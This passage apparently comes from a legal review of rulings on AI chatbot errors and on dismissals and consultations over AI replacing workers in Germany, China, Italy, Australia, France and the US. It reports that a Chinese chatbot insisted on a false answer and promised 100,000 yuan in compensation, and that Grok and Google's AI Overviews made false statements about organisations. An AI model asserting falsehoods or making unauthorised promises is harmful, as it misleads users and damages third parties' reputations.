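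The clinic also argued that it owed only the lighter duties that German law imposes on businesses such as online marketplaces, which may have to take reasonable steps against other people's unlawful conduct. The judges held that a chatbot is not another person, so the clinic had broken the law itself. They added that the clinic would have lost even under the lighter duties, because patients considering cosmetic procedures would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications and health businesses must meet especially strict requirements. The repair had also been easy, so the clinic could reasonably have made it before launching the chatbot.

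This last point gives deployers more practical guidance than the Air Canada decision. A clinic, bank or airline can list the questions its customers are most likely to ask and check the chatbot's answers before launch. The judges expressly left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions.

Public awareness that AI makes mistakes did not help the clinic either. The judges thought many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they regard machines as less prone to error than people. They added that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot if customers generally distrusted such answers.

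The court ordered the clinic to pay the 260 euros and to stop using the three titles, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach. It gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a July case summary by the law firm CMS, lists the judgment as not final. No ruling by the Federal Court of Justice was known as of early December 2026.

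### False statements about other people

The airline and the clinic each used a chatbot to answer questions about themselves. Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions about almost anything and publishes replies from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any state money.

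On 23 September, seven weeks after the post, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against the operator (LG Hamburg, 2025). This is a provisional order that a court can make without a full trial, and here the judges made it without a hearing. The allegation damaged Campact's reputation, so the operator had to show that it was true, but submitted nothing on the facts.

The judges dealt with AI in three short paragraphs. They thought users would take the post as fact, particularly since Grok presented its statements as based on facts. They found that the operator had adopted the statements as its own by displaying them on the account. The conclusion is clear, but the judges reached it quickly and nobody contested the facts, which limits how much other courts can learn from it.

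A regional court in Munich explained its reasoning at much greater length. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is from 28 May, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dated it to 12 June. The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, had produced an AI Overview. This is the automatic summary that Google places among its search results. The overview began with "yes" and associated the publishers with dubious practices and subscription traps. Google's system had confused them with other companies and cited a law firm's warning that did not mention them.

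Google relied on a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice that search engines need not check websites before listing them and must act only once someone has told them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this rule did not apply to the overview, because Google's AI had organised the material in its own way and written new statements, including advice. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and people could still use the web without the overviews. Google was therefore directly responsible, and the publishers did not have to prove fault.

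The judges' most persuasive argument is that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false summary that took some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over a statement those websites had never made. The EU's AI Act did not fill this gap. The judges found that, to the extent that it already applied, it offered only a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to existing remedies.

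Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can make a publisher liable even when the article gives a fuller account. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling leaves uncertain whether an operator is responsible for an error that nobody has reported. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, but they did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had not compared the overview with its sources.

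The injunction was provisional and covered most of the disputed statements. Connor reported that Google would appeal. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same feature and refused another application for an interim injunction. A perfume company had claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition because AI Overviews and the search engine's related AI Mode named cheap imitations of its perfumes when users asked for them. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user would see the summaries as a new format for search results and would not expect the search engine to create its own content. In their view, the content depended on what other people had published, and the operator did not steer it.

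The two rulings differ partly because a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. Earlier EU rulings had held that a search engine does not do this by selling advertisements linked to brand names. The Berlin summaries also described real products, while the Munich overview contained an invented connection. A later court could follow both rulings by holding operators responsible for what their AI adds but not for what it accurately repeats.

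Even so, the two courts made incompatible findings about what users understand and who controls the text. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, favours the Berlin approach as closer to the traditional European distinction between creating content and helping people find it. It adds that, for search engines, the duty to investigate complaints may matter more than whose statement an overview is.

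### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user, Mr Liang, asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. According to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), it gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses, insisted when he objected that the campus existed, and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he supplied information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and operated the chatbot.

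The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives December 2025. January must be too late, because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect.

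The judges held that the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a legal person and cannot express an intention to be bound. It was not the company's agent or messenger either, and according to Sixth Tone, the court found that the developer had not authorised it to express intent on the company's behalf. Mr Liang also could not reasonably treat such uncertain output as a commitment by the company.

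On the remaining claim, over the false information itself, the company argued that it had taken enough care and that Mr Liang had suffered no loss. The judges decided that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so Mr Liang had to show that the company was at fault. Under Chinese law, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault. The judges feared that applying stricter liability to chatbots would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

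On the standard of care, the judges said that providers must control illegal content strictly but are not legally obliged to guarantee that every answer is accurate, which would be technically unrealistic for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject. Providers must also tell users clearly about the chatbot's limitations and use industry-standard safety measures. Chatbots for healthcare or psychological counselling must meet higher requirements. The judges found no fault in this case because the company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and had produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. They also emphasised that Mr Liang had suffered no actual harm.

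The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers point out that the ruling does not settle what providers owe when false output contributes to injury or death, a question also at issue in lawsuits over self-harm. They relied on the court's announcement because the full judgment was not public when they wrote in February 2026. Other providers therefore have a fairly detailed account of what the court required but cannot check it against the evidence.

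### Where the rulings agree and conflict

| Case | What the AI system spoke about | Legal basis | Was fault required? | Effect of warnings or users' caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, February 2024 | The airline's own fares | Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | A link to the correct policy was no defence | Damages |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Another organisation | Protection of reputation | No | Grok's claim to be factual counted against the operator | Interim injunction |
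| Hangzhou, December 2025 | A university, and compensation for errors | Negligence; law on promises | Yes | Warnings helped the provider | Claim dismissed; final |
| Hamm, May 2026 | The clinic's own doctors | Misleading commercial conduct | No | General awareness of AI errors was no defence | Injunction; appeal allowed |
| Munich, May 2026 | Other companies | Protection of reputation | No, but a complaint may be necessary | Links to sources were no defence | Interim injunction; appeal announced |
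| Berlin, June 2026 | Other companies' products | Trade marks and unfair competition | Not decided | Users' understanding helped the search engine | Injunction refused |

The Air Canada and Hamm rulings both support holding a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers about the business, as it would be for the text of its website. DLA Piper sees the clinic's case and one other as early signs that judges will treat chatbots and static web content alike. This norm is sensible because an airline knows its fares and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so both can easily check the answers their chatbots are most likely to give. A deployer in another country would be prudent to follow it, although the Canadian decision is only persuasive authority and the German one is open to appeal.

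The Hangzhou ruling does not directly contradict this norm, because the provider ran a general assistant and was not informing a customer about its own services. But although Rivers and the Hangzhou judges both started from the idea that a chatbot is not a separate legal person, Rivers concluded that the airline was responsible for the answer, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that nobody had made a promise.

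The two results are compatible if we separate promises from false information. A contractual promise binds a company only if the company can be taken to have made it. Careless misinformation can create liability without a promise, but the customer must have lost something by relying on it. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's information when buying two tickets, while Mr Liang only wanted the money the chatbot had offered. Neither ruling therefore obliges a business to honour whatever users can get its chatbot to offer, although the damages gave Moffatt roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

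The disagreement over fault is also smaller than it appears in the table. Moffatt and Mr Liang wanted compensation, and both had to show that the company had been careless. The successful German claimants asked the court to stop a statement, which German law allows without proof of fault. They would normally have had to prove fault to get damages for injury to their reputation. The two compensation cases differed mainly in their evidence, because the Chinese company documented its safeguards and Air Canada documented nothing. Ivy Liang advises AI providers to keep records of their warnings, incidents and handling of complaints, and an airline would have good reason to do the same.

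The courts disagree about warnings. The Hangzhou judges thought users could not reasonably rely on a chatbot's promise because its output is inherently uncertain. The Hamm judges thought many consumers trust machines more than people, but cited no survey to support this. Research on users could test these opposite assumptions about how people behave. Until then, a company cannot safely assume that a prominent warning will protect it in Germany. The clinic in the Hamm case had relied only on the public's general knowledge of AI, so the ruling does not settle what effect a clear notice beside each answer would have.

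A warning should count for less when the victim is not the user. Mr Liang saw the notices and could have checked the university's website before relying on the chatbot. Campact and the Munich publishers never agreed to the terms of Grok or Google, and a notice that some answers may be wrong would not have repaired their reputations. This is a good reason to hold operators more strictly responsible for statements about other people than for wrong answers to users.

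The other real conflict, over whether a search summary is the operator's own statement, may last for some time. Germany does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction proceedings, so the Munich and Berlin disputes can reach that court only if a party brings a full action. The clinic's case can reach it, but a ruling on a business that describes its own doctors would not necessarily decide who is responsible when a search engine misdescribes somebody else.

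## Labour tribunals and courts on jobs taken over by AI

An employee may lose a job to AI because the system does the work well enough that the employer no longer needs a person, whereas most people who sued over chatbots complained that the system had got something wrong. Employers are generally free to automate work, so these disputes are about whether replacement by AI is a valid ground for dismissal and what the employer must do first. The employer might have to consult the employee, look for another post or offer retraining.

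Rulings on jobs taken over by AI differ by country. Employees won in three published Chinese cases, while an Italian court upheld a dismissal in which AI had taken over some of the work. An Australian tribunal found a dismissal unfair for reasons that had little to do with AI. French judges have suspended AI tools before anyone had lost a job.

### A "major change in objective circumstances"

Chinese employers need a legal ground to dismiss someone. Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law allows dismissal when a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind the contract makes the contract impossible to perform. The employer must first try to agree on new terms with the employee. If the talks fail, the employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance, according to the translation company CBL Translations. An employee whose dismissal was unlawful can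 claim double the severance. When a company replaces someone with AI, the severance it owes can therefore double if AI does not count as a major change.

In the first of the three cases, from Beijing, a technology company had employed a man named Liu since July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 it switched entirely to automated collection with AI and abolished his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that Liu won in arbitration and then in two courts. The city's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its models for similar disputes.

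The arbitrators applied guidance that Beijing's High People's Court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024. The guidance defines a major change as one that the parties could not foresee when they made the contract and that makes carrying out its main terms impossible, disproportionately expensive or plainly unfair. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确*, a Chinese news report on the case, gives the guidance's typical examples: natural disasters, and relocations or production stoppages that follow from a change in law or policy. The arbitrators found that adopting AI was unlike these. The company had chosen it in order to compete, and by dismissing Liu it had passed an ordinary business risk on to him.

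This reasoning has two weak points. First, companies also choose to merge or relocate, yet Chinese courts commonly accept these as major changes. CBL Translations notes that the former Ministry of Labour's examples included restructuring and changes of business model, which seem to describe what Liu's employer did. The Beijing guidance is narrower, however, and courts have wide discretion in applying the article. Second, hardly anyone who hired a map-data collector in 2009 could have predicted how AI would do the job in 2024. The arbitrators' conclusion on foreseeability makes more sense if the company only had to foresee that technology would change somehow.

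Liu would probably have won even if the arbitrators had accepted AI as a major change. The company could not prove that it had discussed new contract terms with him, which Article 40(3) requires before dismissal.

According to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, Zhou joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked large language models' responses to users and filtered out illegal content. When the models took over much of this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, about twelve and a half months of his old salary. Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, where he won.

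The company sued in August 2025, lost in the district court and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which rejected the appeal and published the case on 28 April 2026. The judges said that a major change typically means an event such as a relocation or merger, and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the company's grounds were not "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". A company in real financial trouble might therefore get a different ruling.

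The judges also found the alternative post unreasonable because it paid 40 per cent less. Other employers still do not know whether a cut of 10 per cent would be acceptable.

In the Guangzhou case, a graphic designer named Wei had worked at a technology company for more than three years when AI took over his tasks. The company dismissed him, citing a major change, and paid him 41,000 yuan in severance. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* quotes Judge Chen Shiyuan: "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees." She added that companies should offer other positions or training before ending a contract.

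The three cases share most of their reasoning. Adopting AI is a business decision, and the company should bear the risks because it also gets the savings. It must therefore try to keep the employee in some reasonable role. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), the Hangzhou case also led to recommendations that firms retrain staff or reassign them on fair terms. An employer can follow this norm without knowing how the courts understand AI, which makes it clearer than the finding of negligence against Air Canada.

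These rulings do not ban dismissals that result from AI. Taylor Wessing points to two other routes in the same statute. Under Article 36, the employer and employee can agree to end the contract, usually because the employer pays enough for the employee to accept. Article 41 allows redundancies after a restructuring or "major technological innovation", which describes the adoption of AI much better than "objective circumstances" does. But it covers only layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and the employer must first hear from the union or staff and report its plan to the labour authorities. Oddly, Chinese law therefore gives a large company an express technological ground for laying off 20 people but not for replacing one designer.

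### The graphic designer in Rome

An Italian designer lost a case that looks similar to Wei's. A cybersecurity company in Rome hired her in March 2022 and dismissed her on 2 May 2023, saying it was reorganising and had abolished her position. She argued that this was a pretext and that a colleague had taken over her tasks. On 19 November 2025, Judge Paola Lucarelli set out the reasons for rejecting the claim in judgment no. 9135, Tribunale di Roma (2025).

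Italian law allows dismissal for a "justified objective reason", meaning one that comes from the business and not from the employee's conduct. The employer must prove that its business need was real, that this need caused the dismissal, and that it could not redeploy the employee. If it proves all three, its interest in removing a post it no longer needs prevails over the employee's interest in keeping the job.

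Several people and documents confirmed that the company was in serious trouble. American investment had stopped, and in September 2022 managers decided to cut the American staff first, but that did not save enough. The company changed from a joint-stock company to a simpler limited company, received an eviction order for unpaid rent on its head office and began a formal procedure for negotiating with its creditors. It decided to keep its two main products, which needed software developers and cyber-intelligence analysts, and to cut design and marketing.

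On redeployment, the judge followed Court of Cassation rulings since 2016 that place the whole burden of proof on the employer. Since nobody can directly prove that no vacancy existed, the employer may show that it had filled all its posts and hired nobody for a reasonable time after the dismissal. The company's staff was shrinking, and the designer had no experience in software development or cyber intelligence. She had suggested a role in web design, but the judge accepted evidence that it required different skills. By then she had found a permanent job elsewhere and was seeking only compensation.

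AI came up in the case when the company explained who had taken over her work. The marketing manager, who became her team leader, testified that he had started using AI tools because the company was in decline. He said the tools produced good work, saved money and were faster, so he did more and more of her tasks himself. Some of the work also stopped, as the company no longer updated the graphics for one product and the team behind the other reduced its graphics to a single image. The manager left in December 2024 and said that the company had ignored his demands for unpaid wages, so he had no obvious reason to help it.

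The result would probably have been the same if the company had never used AI. The manager could have made the few remaining images by hand or left them out, and the judge would still have found a crisis, a reason to cut design and no suitable vacancy. If there had been a vacancy the dismissed employee could fill, the company would have lost however well the AI tools worked. If the company had been profitable, it would have needed another genuine reason for abolishing the post, and AI might then have mattered much more.

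The title of a commentary by Bellini and Nigro (2026), *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, presents the judgment as accepting the use of AI in a reorganisation that leads to dismissal. Their text is more careful, describing AI as the new element in the case but saying that the judge noted it only as a fact and gave it no particular legal weight. Even so, they write that besides cutting costs, the company also aimed to make design more efficient by delegating it to AI. The testimony gives less support to this second aim, since the manager turned to AI as the money ran out.

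More importantly, they argue that a profitable company might also win. The Court of Cassation has upheld dismissals that only made a business more efficient or profitable, without any crisis. Italian judges may check that a reorganisation is genuine but may not decide whether it is wise, because the constitution protects private enterprise. A company that replaced a designer with AI purely to save her salary would have lost in Guangzhou, but in Italy it could rely on this case law if it had really abolished the post and had no other work for her.

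Bellini and Nigro think AI could also make the employer's case easier to prove, because the employer could show a judge its prompts and the resulting images next to the employee's earlier work. That seems persuasive for images, but less so for jobs where much of the work leaves no documents. They also ask whether replacing whole categories of staff would conflict with the same article of the constitution, which bars private enterprise from working against "social utility". The Rome case did not raise this question, because the company could not pay its rent and was not replacing its workforce to raise profits.

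An early Italian ruling on a job partly taken over by AI involved a failing company, while many employers that adopt AI are doing well. This makes the ruling a good example of Schauer's worry about unrepresentative cases. Lawyers who cite it as general approval for replacing staff with AI would overstate what it decided.

### Half an hour in Sydney

The Australian case reached the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for employment disputes. LVL80, a supplier of tower cranes, employed a contracts administrator in Sydney on A$155,000 a year. In September 2025 it began recruiting a senior lawyer, and the administrator worried that the role would overlap with his own. Less than three months later the company made him redundant. According to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026), one of its reasons was that AI could perform some of his functions.

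In Australia a dismissal cannot be unfair if it was a "genuine redundancy". For the redundancy to be genuine, the employer must no longer need anyone to do the job because its operations have changed. The employer must also have consulted the employee if an industry award, which sets minimum conditions for a sector, requires it, as HCAMag's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice* explains in reporting another case. The redundancy is not genuine if the employer could reasonably have redeployed the employee.

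LVL80 held one meeting of at most 30 minutes with the administrator. The company had three vacancies at the time, and he was interested in one, a sales and operations job at a much lower salary. LVL80 considered him unsuitable and dismissed him the same day. Commissioner Sarah McKinnon found that the company had in effect made its decision before the meeting and that he could have done the vacant job. He had "no meaningful opportunity to contribute to the decision-making process", and the redundancy was not genuine. She awarded him just under 18,000 dollars, including almost 6,000 for his pension fund, which is worth roughly six weeks of his salary.

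The administrator had also argued that AI could not fully automate his work, because winning contracts and negotiating with clients took commercial judgment. McKinnon accepted that the company had shared some of his tasks among colleagues but said that this is common in redundancies and does not make them unlawful. The outcome depended on how LVL80 handled the meeting and the vacancy. If it had given the administrator proper warning and discussed the other job seriously, the claim that AI could do part of his work might never have needed testing.

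Two recent decisions that did not involve AI support this reading. In June 2026 the Commission ordered the electrical contractor Kerfoot to pay a projects coordinator 19,108 dollars plus pension contributions. According to HCAMag's *Worker trains her own replacement, then wins unfair dismissal case*, the company had made her redundant after asking her to train the new employee who was taking over her duties. In the Fair Work Commission's *Paul Edwards v Inspired Building Pty Ltd* (2025), a building company lost because it had not met the consultation requirements of its award. An employee replaced by a colleague can therefore expect similar treatment, and even a similar sum, to one whose employer mentions AI.

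Redeployment may become the harder part of the Australian test. A coal mine near Sydney cut 90 jobs while still paying contractors, and 22 former employees argued that it should have given them the contractors' work. Chambers, a legal publisher, reads the High Court's 2025 ruling in the case, *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley*, as requiring employers to consider ending contractors' engagements before dismissing their own staff. It is an open question whether an employer might also have to consider taking work back from software. A court could reasonably treat software differently, since giving its work to an employee would undo the reorganisation rather than fill an existing job, as replacing a contractor does.

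### French works councils and the "pilot phase"

In France, employees' representatives have gone to court before any dismissals. Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code requires a company with at least 50 employees to inform and consult its works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is advisory, but the company may not implement the project during the consultation.

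On 14 February 2025, the court in Nanterre, near Paris, issued one of the first orders to apply this duty to AI tools. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the company told its works council about several AI applications in January 2024 but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council sued again because employees were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them.

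The judge held that the "pilot phase" was the first stage of deployment rather than a test, because all the employees concerned were using the new tools, at least in part, in their real work. The judge therefore suspended the tools until the consultation ended. In the employment-law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the lawyer Maïté Ollivier reports a penalty of 1,000 euros for each day of breach and 5,000 euros in provisional damages for the council. She traces the distinction between testing and deployment to a Paris order of January 2024 about another AI-based system, a platform on which employees recorded the time they spent on each task. The judge in that case required consultation because the company had already decided to introduce such a system and the trial was only a step towards doing so.

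Two more orders followed in 2025. In July the court in Créteil ruled against two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital, which publishes trade magazines. The judge rejected management's argument that generative AI was not a new technology, finding that it plainly was and that it could affect journalists' working conditions. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first order to rely expressly on the introduction of new technologies. According to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the union SNJ, the publisher had to switch off every generative AI tool it had given its staff and pay each council 5,000 euros in damages and 2,000 in costs.

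In September 2025 a Paris judge suspended the rollout of MedIAGen, an AI tool at the broadcaster France Télévisions, with a penalty of 1,500 euros a day, because the broadcaster had never consulted its works council about it. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) describes MedIAGen as a secure platform through which staff could use commercial AI models and build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since the spring of 2024, and the broadcaster planned to open it to everyone. The council had given its opinion in 2022 on a second tool, Raiponse, a chatbot for questions about human resources. The judge saw no need to consult the council again when the broadcaster replaced the chatbot's software with a large language model.

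The decision on Raiponse is hard to defend on technical grounds. The new version could summarise, translate and draft text, which goes well beyond looking up answers on a fixed list of subjects. The judge still found no proof of a change in technology or of new functions that could affect staff. She reasoned partly that the old chatbot already risked misleading employees about their rights, since about 15 per cent of its answers had been wrong. A judge in urgent proceedings also has to rely on what the parties submit, and the council had said little about what the upgrade would change.

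In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with the firm, criticises the other half of the decision. The judge admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how MedIAGen would affect jobs, but ordered consultation because of its potential effects. Loiseau thinks a council should first have to identify a foreseeable risk, especially after 800 people had used the tool for months. His point about evidence is fair, but the employer held most of it. A council that had to prove the effects before being consulted would need the information that a consultation is supposed to provide.

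The judge refused to award damages because the broadcaster had at least an arguable case that it did not need to consult. This reduces one disadvantage of case-by-case law, since a deployer that misreads an unsettled duty in good faith may have to stop and consult but will not necessarily owe damages.

The engineering company CS Group France replaced a program for recording employees' skills with two others. The old program already used AI, and the new ones did not do much more. In Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), an order of 29 January, the judge still required consultation. According to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, this was because the company was extending the tools to all its employees and would use their data in annual reviews. The judge gave more weight to how the employer used the software than to how new it was. This approach is more durable than the one in the Raiponse decision,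 because nobody has to decide when one kind of language software becomes a new technology.

Less than two weeks later, on 10 February, a Paris judge ruled for an employer that had let volunteers try Microsoft's Copilot assistant for four months. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that the judge saw no need for the company to consult the council. The trial was short, the company had not yet decided to deploy the tool, and it was not meant for particular tasks or posts. The ruling is compatible with the Nanterre order of 2025. A company may test an AI tool on volunteers for a limited time before it decides whether to deploy it, but it should consult the council before a whole group of employees starts working with the tool.

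The Paris Court of Appeal is the highest court known to have ruled on the question. On 21 May 2026 it suspended a specialist media company's AI tools, including an editorial assistant that could transcribe recordings, correct text and suggest headlines. The judges held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if the rest of the industry already uses it. It made no difference that some employees had been using AI on their own initiative, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The earlier orders were provisional decisions by single judges, so the appeal ruling gives employers a firmer basis for planning.

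A French employer can still introduce AI and cut jobs after its works council gives an unfavourable opinion. At Infopro Digital, the councils' experts worked for two months from late September 2025. The journalists' union SNJ-CGT (2025) said the experts' findings strengthened its concerns and called on management to revise its plans urgently, which management did not have to do. But the publisher had to keep its AI tools switched off from July until the consultation ended, at least four months later. It would have lost much less time by consulting before launch.

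The French approach also deals with questions that judges are poorly placed to decide. Choosing which tasks to automate across a newsroom is a polycentric problem in Fuller's sense, because each change affects other people's work. The French judges ordered the two sides to discuss it rather than deciding it themselves. In a union's dispute with the news organisation Politico, an American arbitrator likewise enforced a duty to give notice of AI tools.

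### Ordinary dismissal law, mostly

| Dispute | Test applied | Role of AI | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing (Liu) | Did a major, unforeseeable change make the contract impossible to perform? | The stated ground; the arbitrators called it a business choice | Unlawful dismissal | Double severance |
| Hangzhou (Zhou) | The same, and was the alternative post reasonable? | The main reason for the lost post | Unlawful dismissal | Additional compensation |
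| Guangzhou (Wei) | The same, with a duty to offer other work or training first | The reason for the lost post | Unlawful dismissal | 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 |
| Rome | Was the business need real, did it cause the dismissal, and was redeployment impossible? | A manager used it for part of the remaining work | Lawful dismissal | None |
| Sydney (LVL80) | Was the redundancy genuine, with consultation and no suitable vacancy? | One of several stated reasons | Unfair dismissal | Almost 18,000 Australian dollars |
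| French works councils, 2025–26 | Is the company introducing technology that could affect staff? | The subject of the dispute | Usually for the council | Suspension until the consultation ends |

None of the dismissal cases required a legal definition of AI. If Liu's employer had replaced him with satellite images and ordinary software, the arbitrators could have written almost the same decision. The Rome and Sydney cases would probably have ended the same way if nobody had mentioned AI. The French duty comes closest to a rule specific to AI, but Article L.2312-8 covers new technologies in general.

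This supports Dickinson's view that general law can handle new technology without special statutes. Still, the Chinese rulings settled whether AI changes an employer's circumstances as much as a merger would, which the statute had left open. Before the rulings, an employer could plausibly argue that it does, and Wei's and Zhou's employers both tried. A lawyer in Beijing, Hangzhou or Guangzhou would now advise against that argument. The rulings apply ordinary dismissal law, but a company deciding what to do with a redundant designer needs to know how that law applies to its case.

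The courts disagree mainly over who should bear the cost of a profitable employer's decision to automate. Chinese judges place it on the employer. Under the Italian case law that Bellini and Nigro describe, it can fall on the employee if the reorganisation is genuine and no other post exists. A multinational company therefore cannot rely on one policy for AI redundancies in every country unless that policy follows the Chinese approach.

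The courts agree more closely about what an employer should do before dismissing anyone. In all three countries, the employer must look seriously for other work for the employee, and a tribunal may want evidence of the search. For lower-paid posts, the employee's wishes seem to matter. Zhou's employer lost after offering a lower-paid post that Zhou rejected, while LVL80 lost after refusing one to an Australian administrator who wanted it despite the salary. Italian employers must also consider lower-level work when the employee has the skills for it. A sensible employer would offer the nearest equivalent post first, mention any lower-paid vacancies, and let the employee decide.

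These rulings contain little about whether AI could do the job. The Rome judge heard only a manager's opinion that the tools were good and cheap, and McKinnon did not need to resolve the argument about commercial judgment. Employers that exaggerate what AI can do may therefore avoid close scrutiny of that claim, although they must still show that they no longer need the post. A tribunal that hears one dismissal also cannot consider how many other employees the same software will displace.

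### What a victory is worth in China

Chinese law gives employees strong protection. Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing, told NPR that it is to some extent stronger than in Germany or the United States. But Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says in the same report that the state has neither the capacity nor, "frankly, the interest" to enforce its own laws rigorously. China's leaders are also pressing companies to adopt AI quickly.

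Officials and courts chose the published employee victories as model cases, and Hangzhou released its set just before International Workers' Day. The cases show how judges want employers to behave, but not how many employees lost, settled or never filed a claim. An employee who files must first go through arbitration and may then face two rounds in court, as Liu and Zhou did. An employer with more money and time can use those appeals to pressure someone who needs a new job.

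The usual remedy, double severance, also gives recent employees little protection. Statutory severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service, so doubling it for someone with three years' service costs the employer three more months of pay. If AI saves the whole salary, the employer recovers that sum within three months, ignoring the price of the software. For Liu, who had about fifteen years of service, recovery would take more than a year. A company automating to save money could therefore start with its newest staff and accept the extra severance for unlawful dismissal as a modest expense.

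Money also does not replace a career. Zhou is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old, and Friedman thinks losing a job at that age could have felt like an existential crisis.

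## Arbitration under union agreements and consumer contracts

Liu and Zhou could take their dismissals to arbitration because Chinese law provides it as a public step before court. An American arbitrator can usually decide a dispute only if both sides agreed to arbitration in a contract. The Federal Arbitration Act makes a written agreement to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless there is a ground for undoing the contract itself, such as fraud. A federal court quoted the Act in *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs LLC* (2025), which concerned ordinary terms of service.

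Arbitration is therefore a strong way to enforce negotiated terms about AI. The arbitrator has to decide only what the parties promised each other, not how general law applies to a new technology, and courts seldom reopen the decision even if they would have read the contract differently. But an arbitrator who interprets one newspaper's agreement with its journalists cannot decide what another newspaper owes its staff, because the second newspaper signed a different agreement or none.

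### Politico's two AI products

Members of the PEN Guild, the union at the American political news organisation Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified their first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from the national union, the contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A second clause, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* (2025), required that AI used by Politico or its employees to assist in newsgathering be "in compliance with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight".

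The 60-day period is a rule in Kaplow's sense because anyone can count the days, although the parties might disagree about which tools materially affect job duties. The oversight clause is a standard, but Politico had already set out much of what it requires in its Stylebook and editorial policies.

The dispute concerned two products. Politico used the first, Live Summaries, to publish AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. In NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), the union complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the Stylebook barred, and misattributed political actions. The second, Report Builder, went live in March 2025 and generated Politico-branded policy reports for paying subscribers. The union said one report treated the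 abortion ruling Roe v. Wade as still in force. Others described the lobbying aims of groups that did not exist.

In August 2024, the union first filed grievances, which are formal claims that an employer has broken the collective agreement. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) describes these as covering both products, but Report Builder launched seven months later, so the first grievance can only have concerned the convention. The two sides did not resolve the complaints, and an arbitrator heard them on 11 July 2025.

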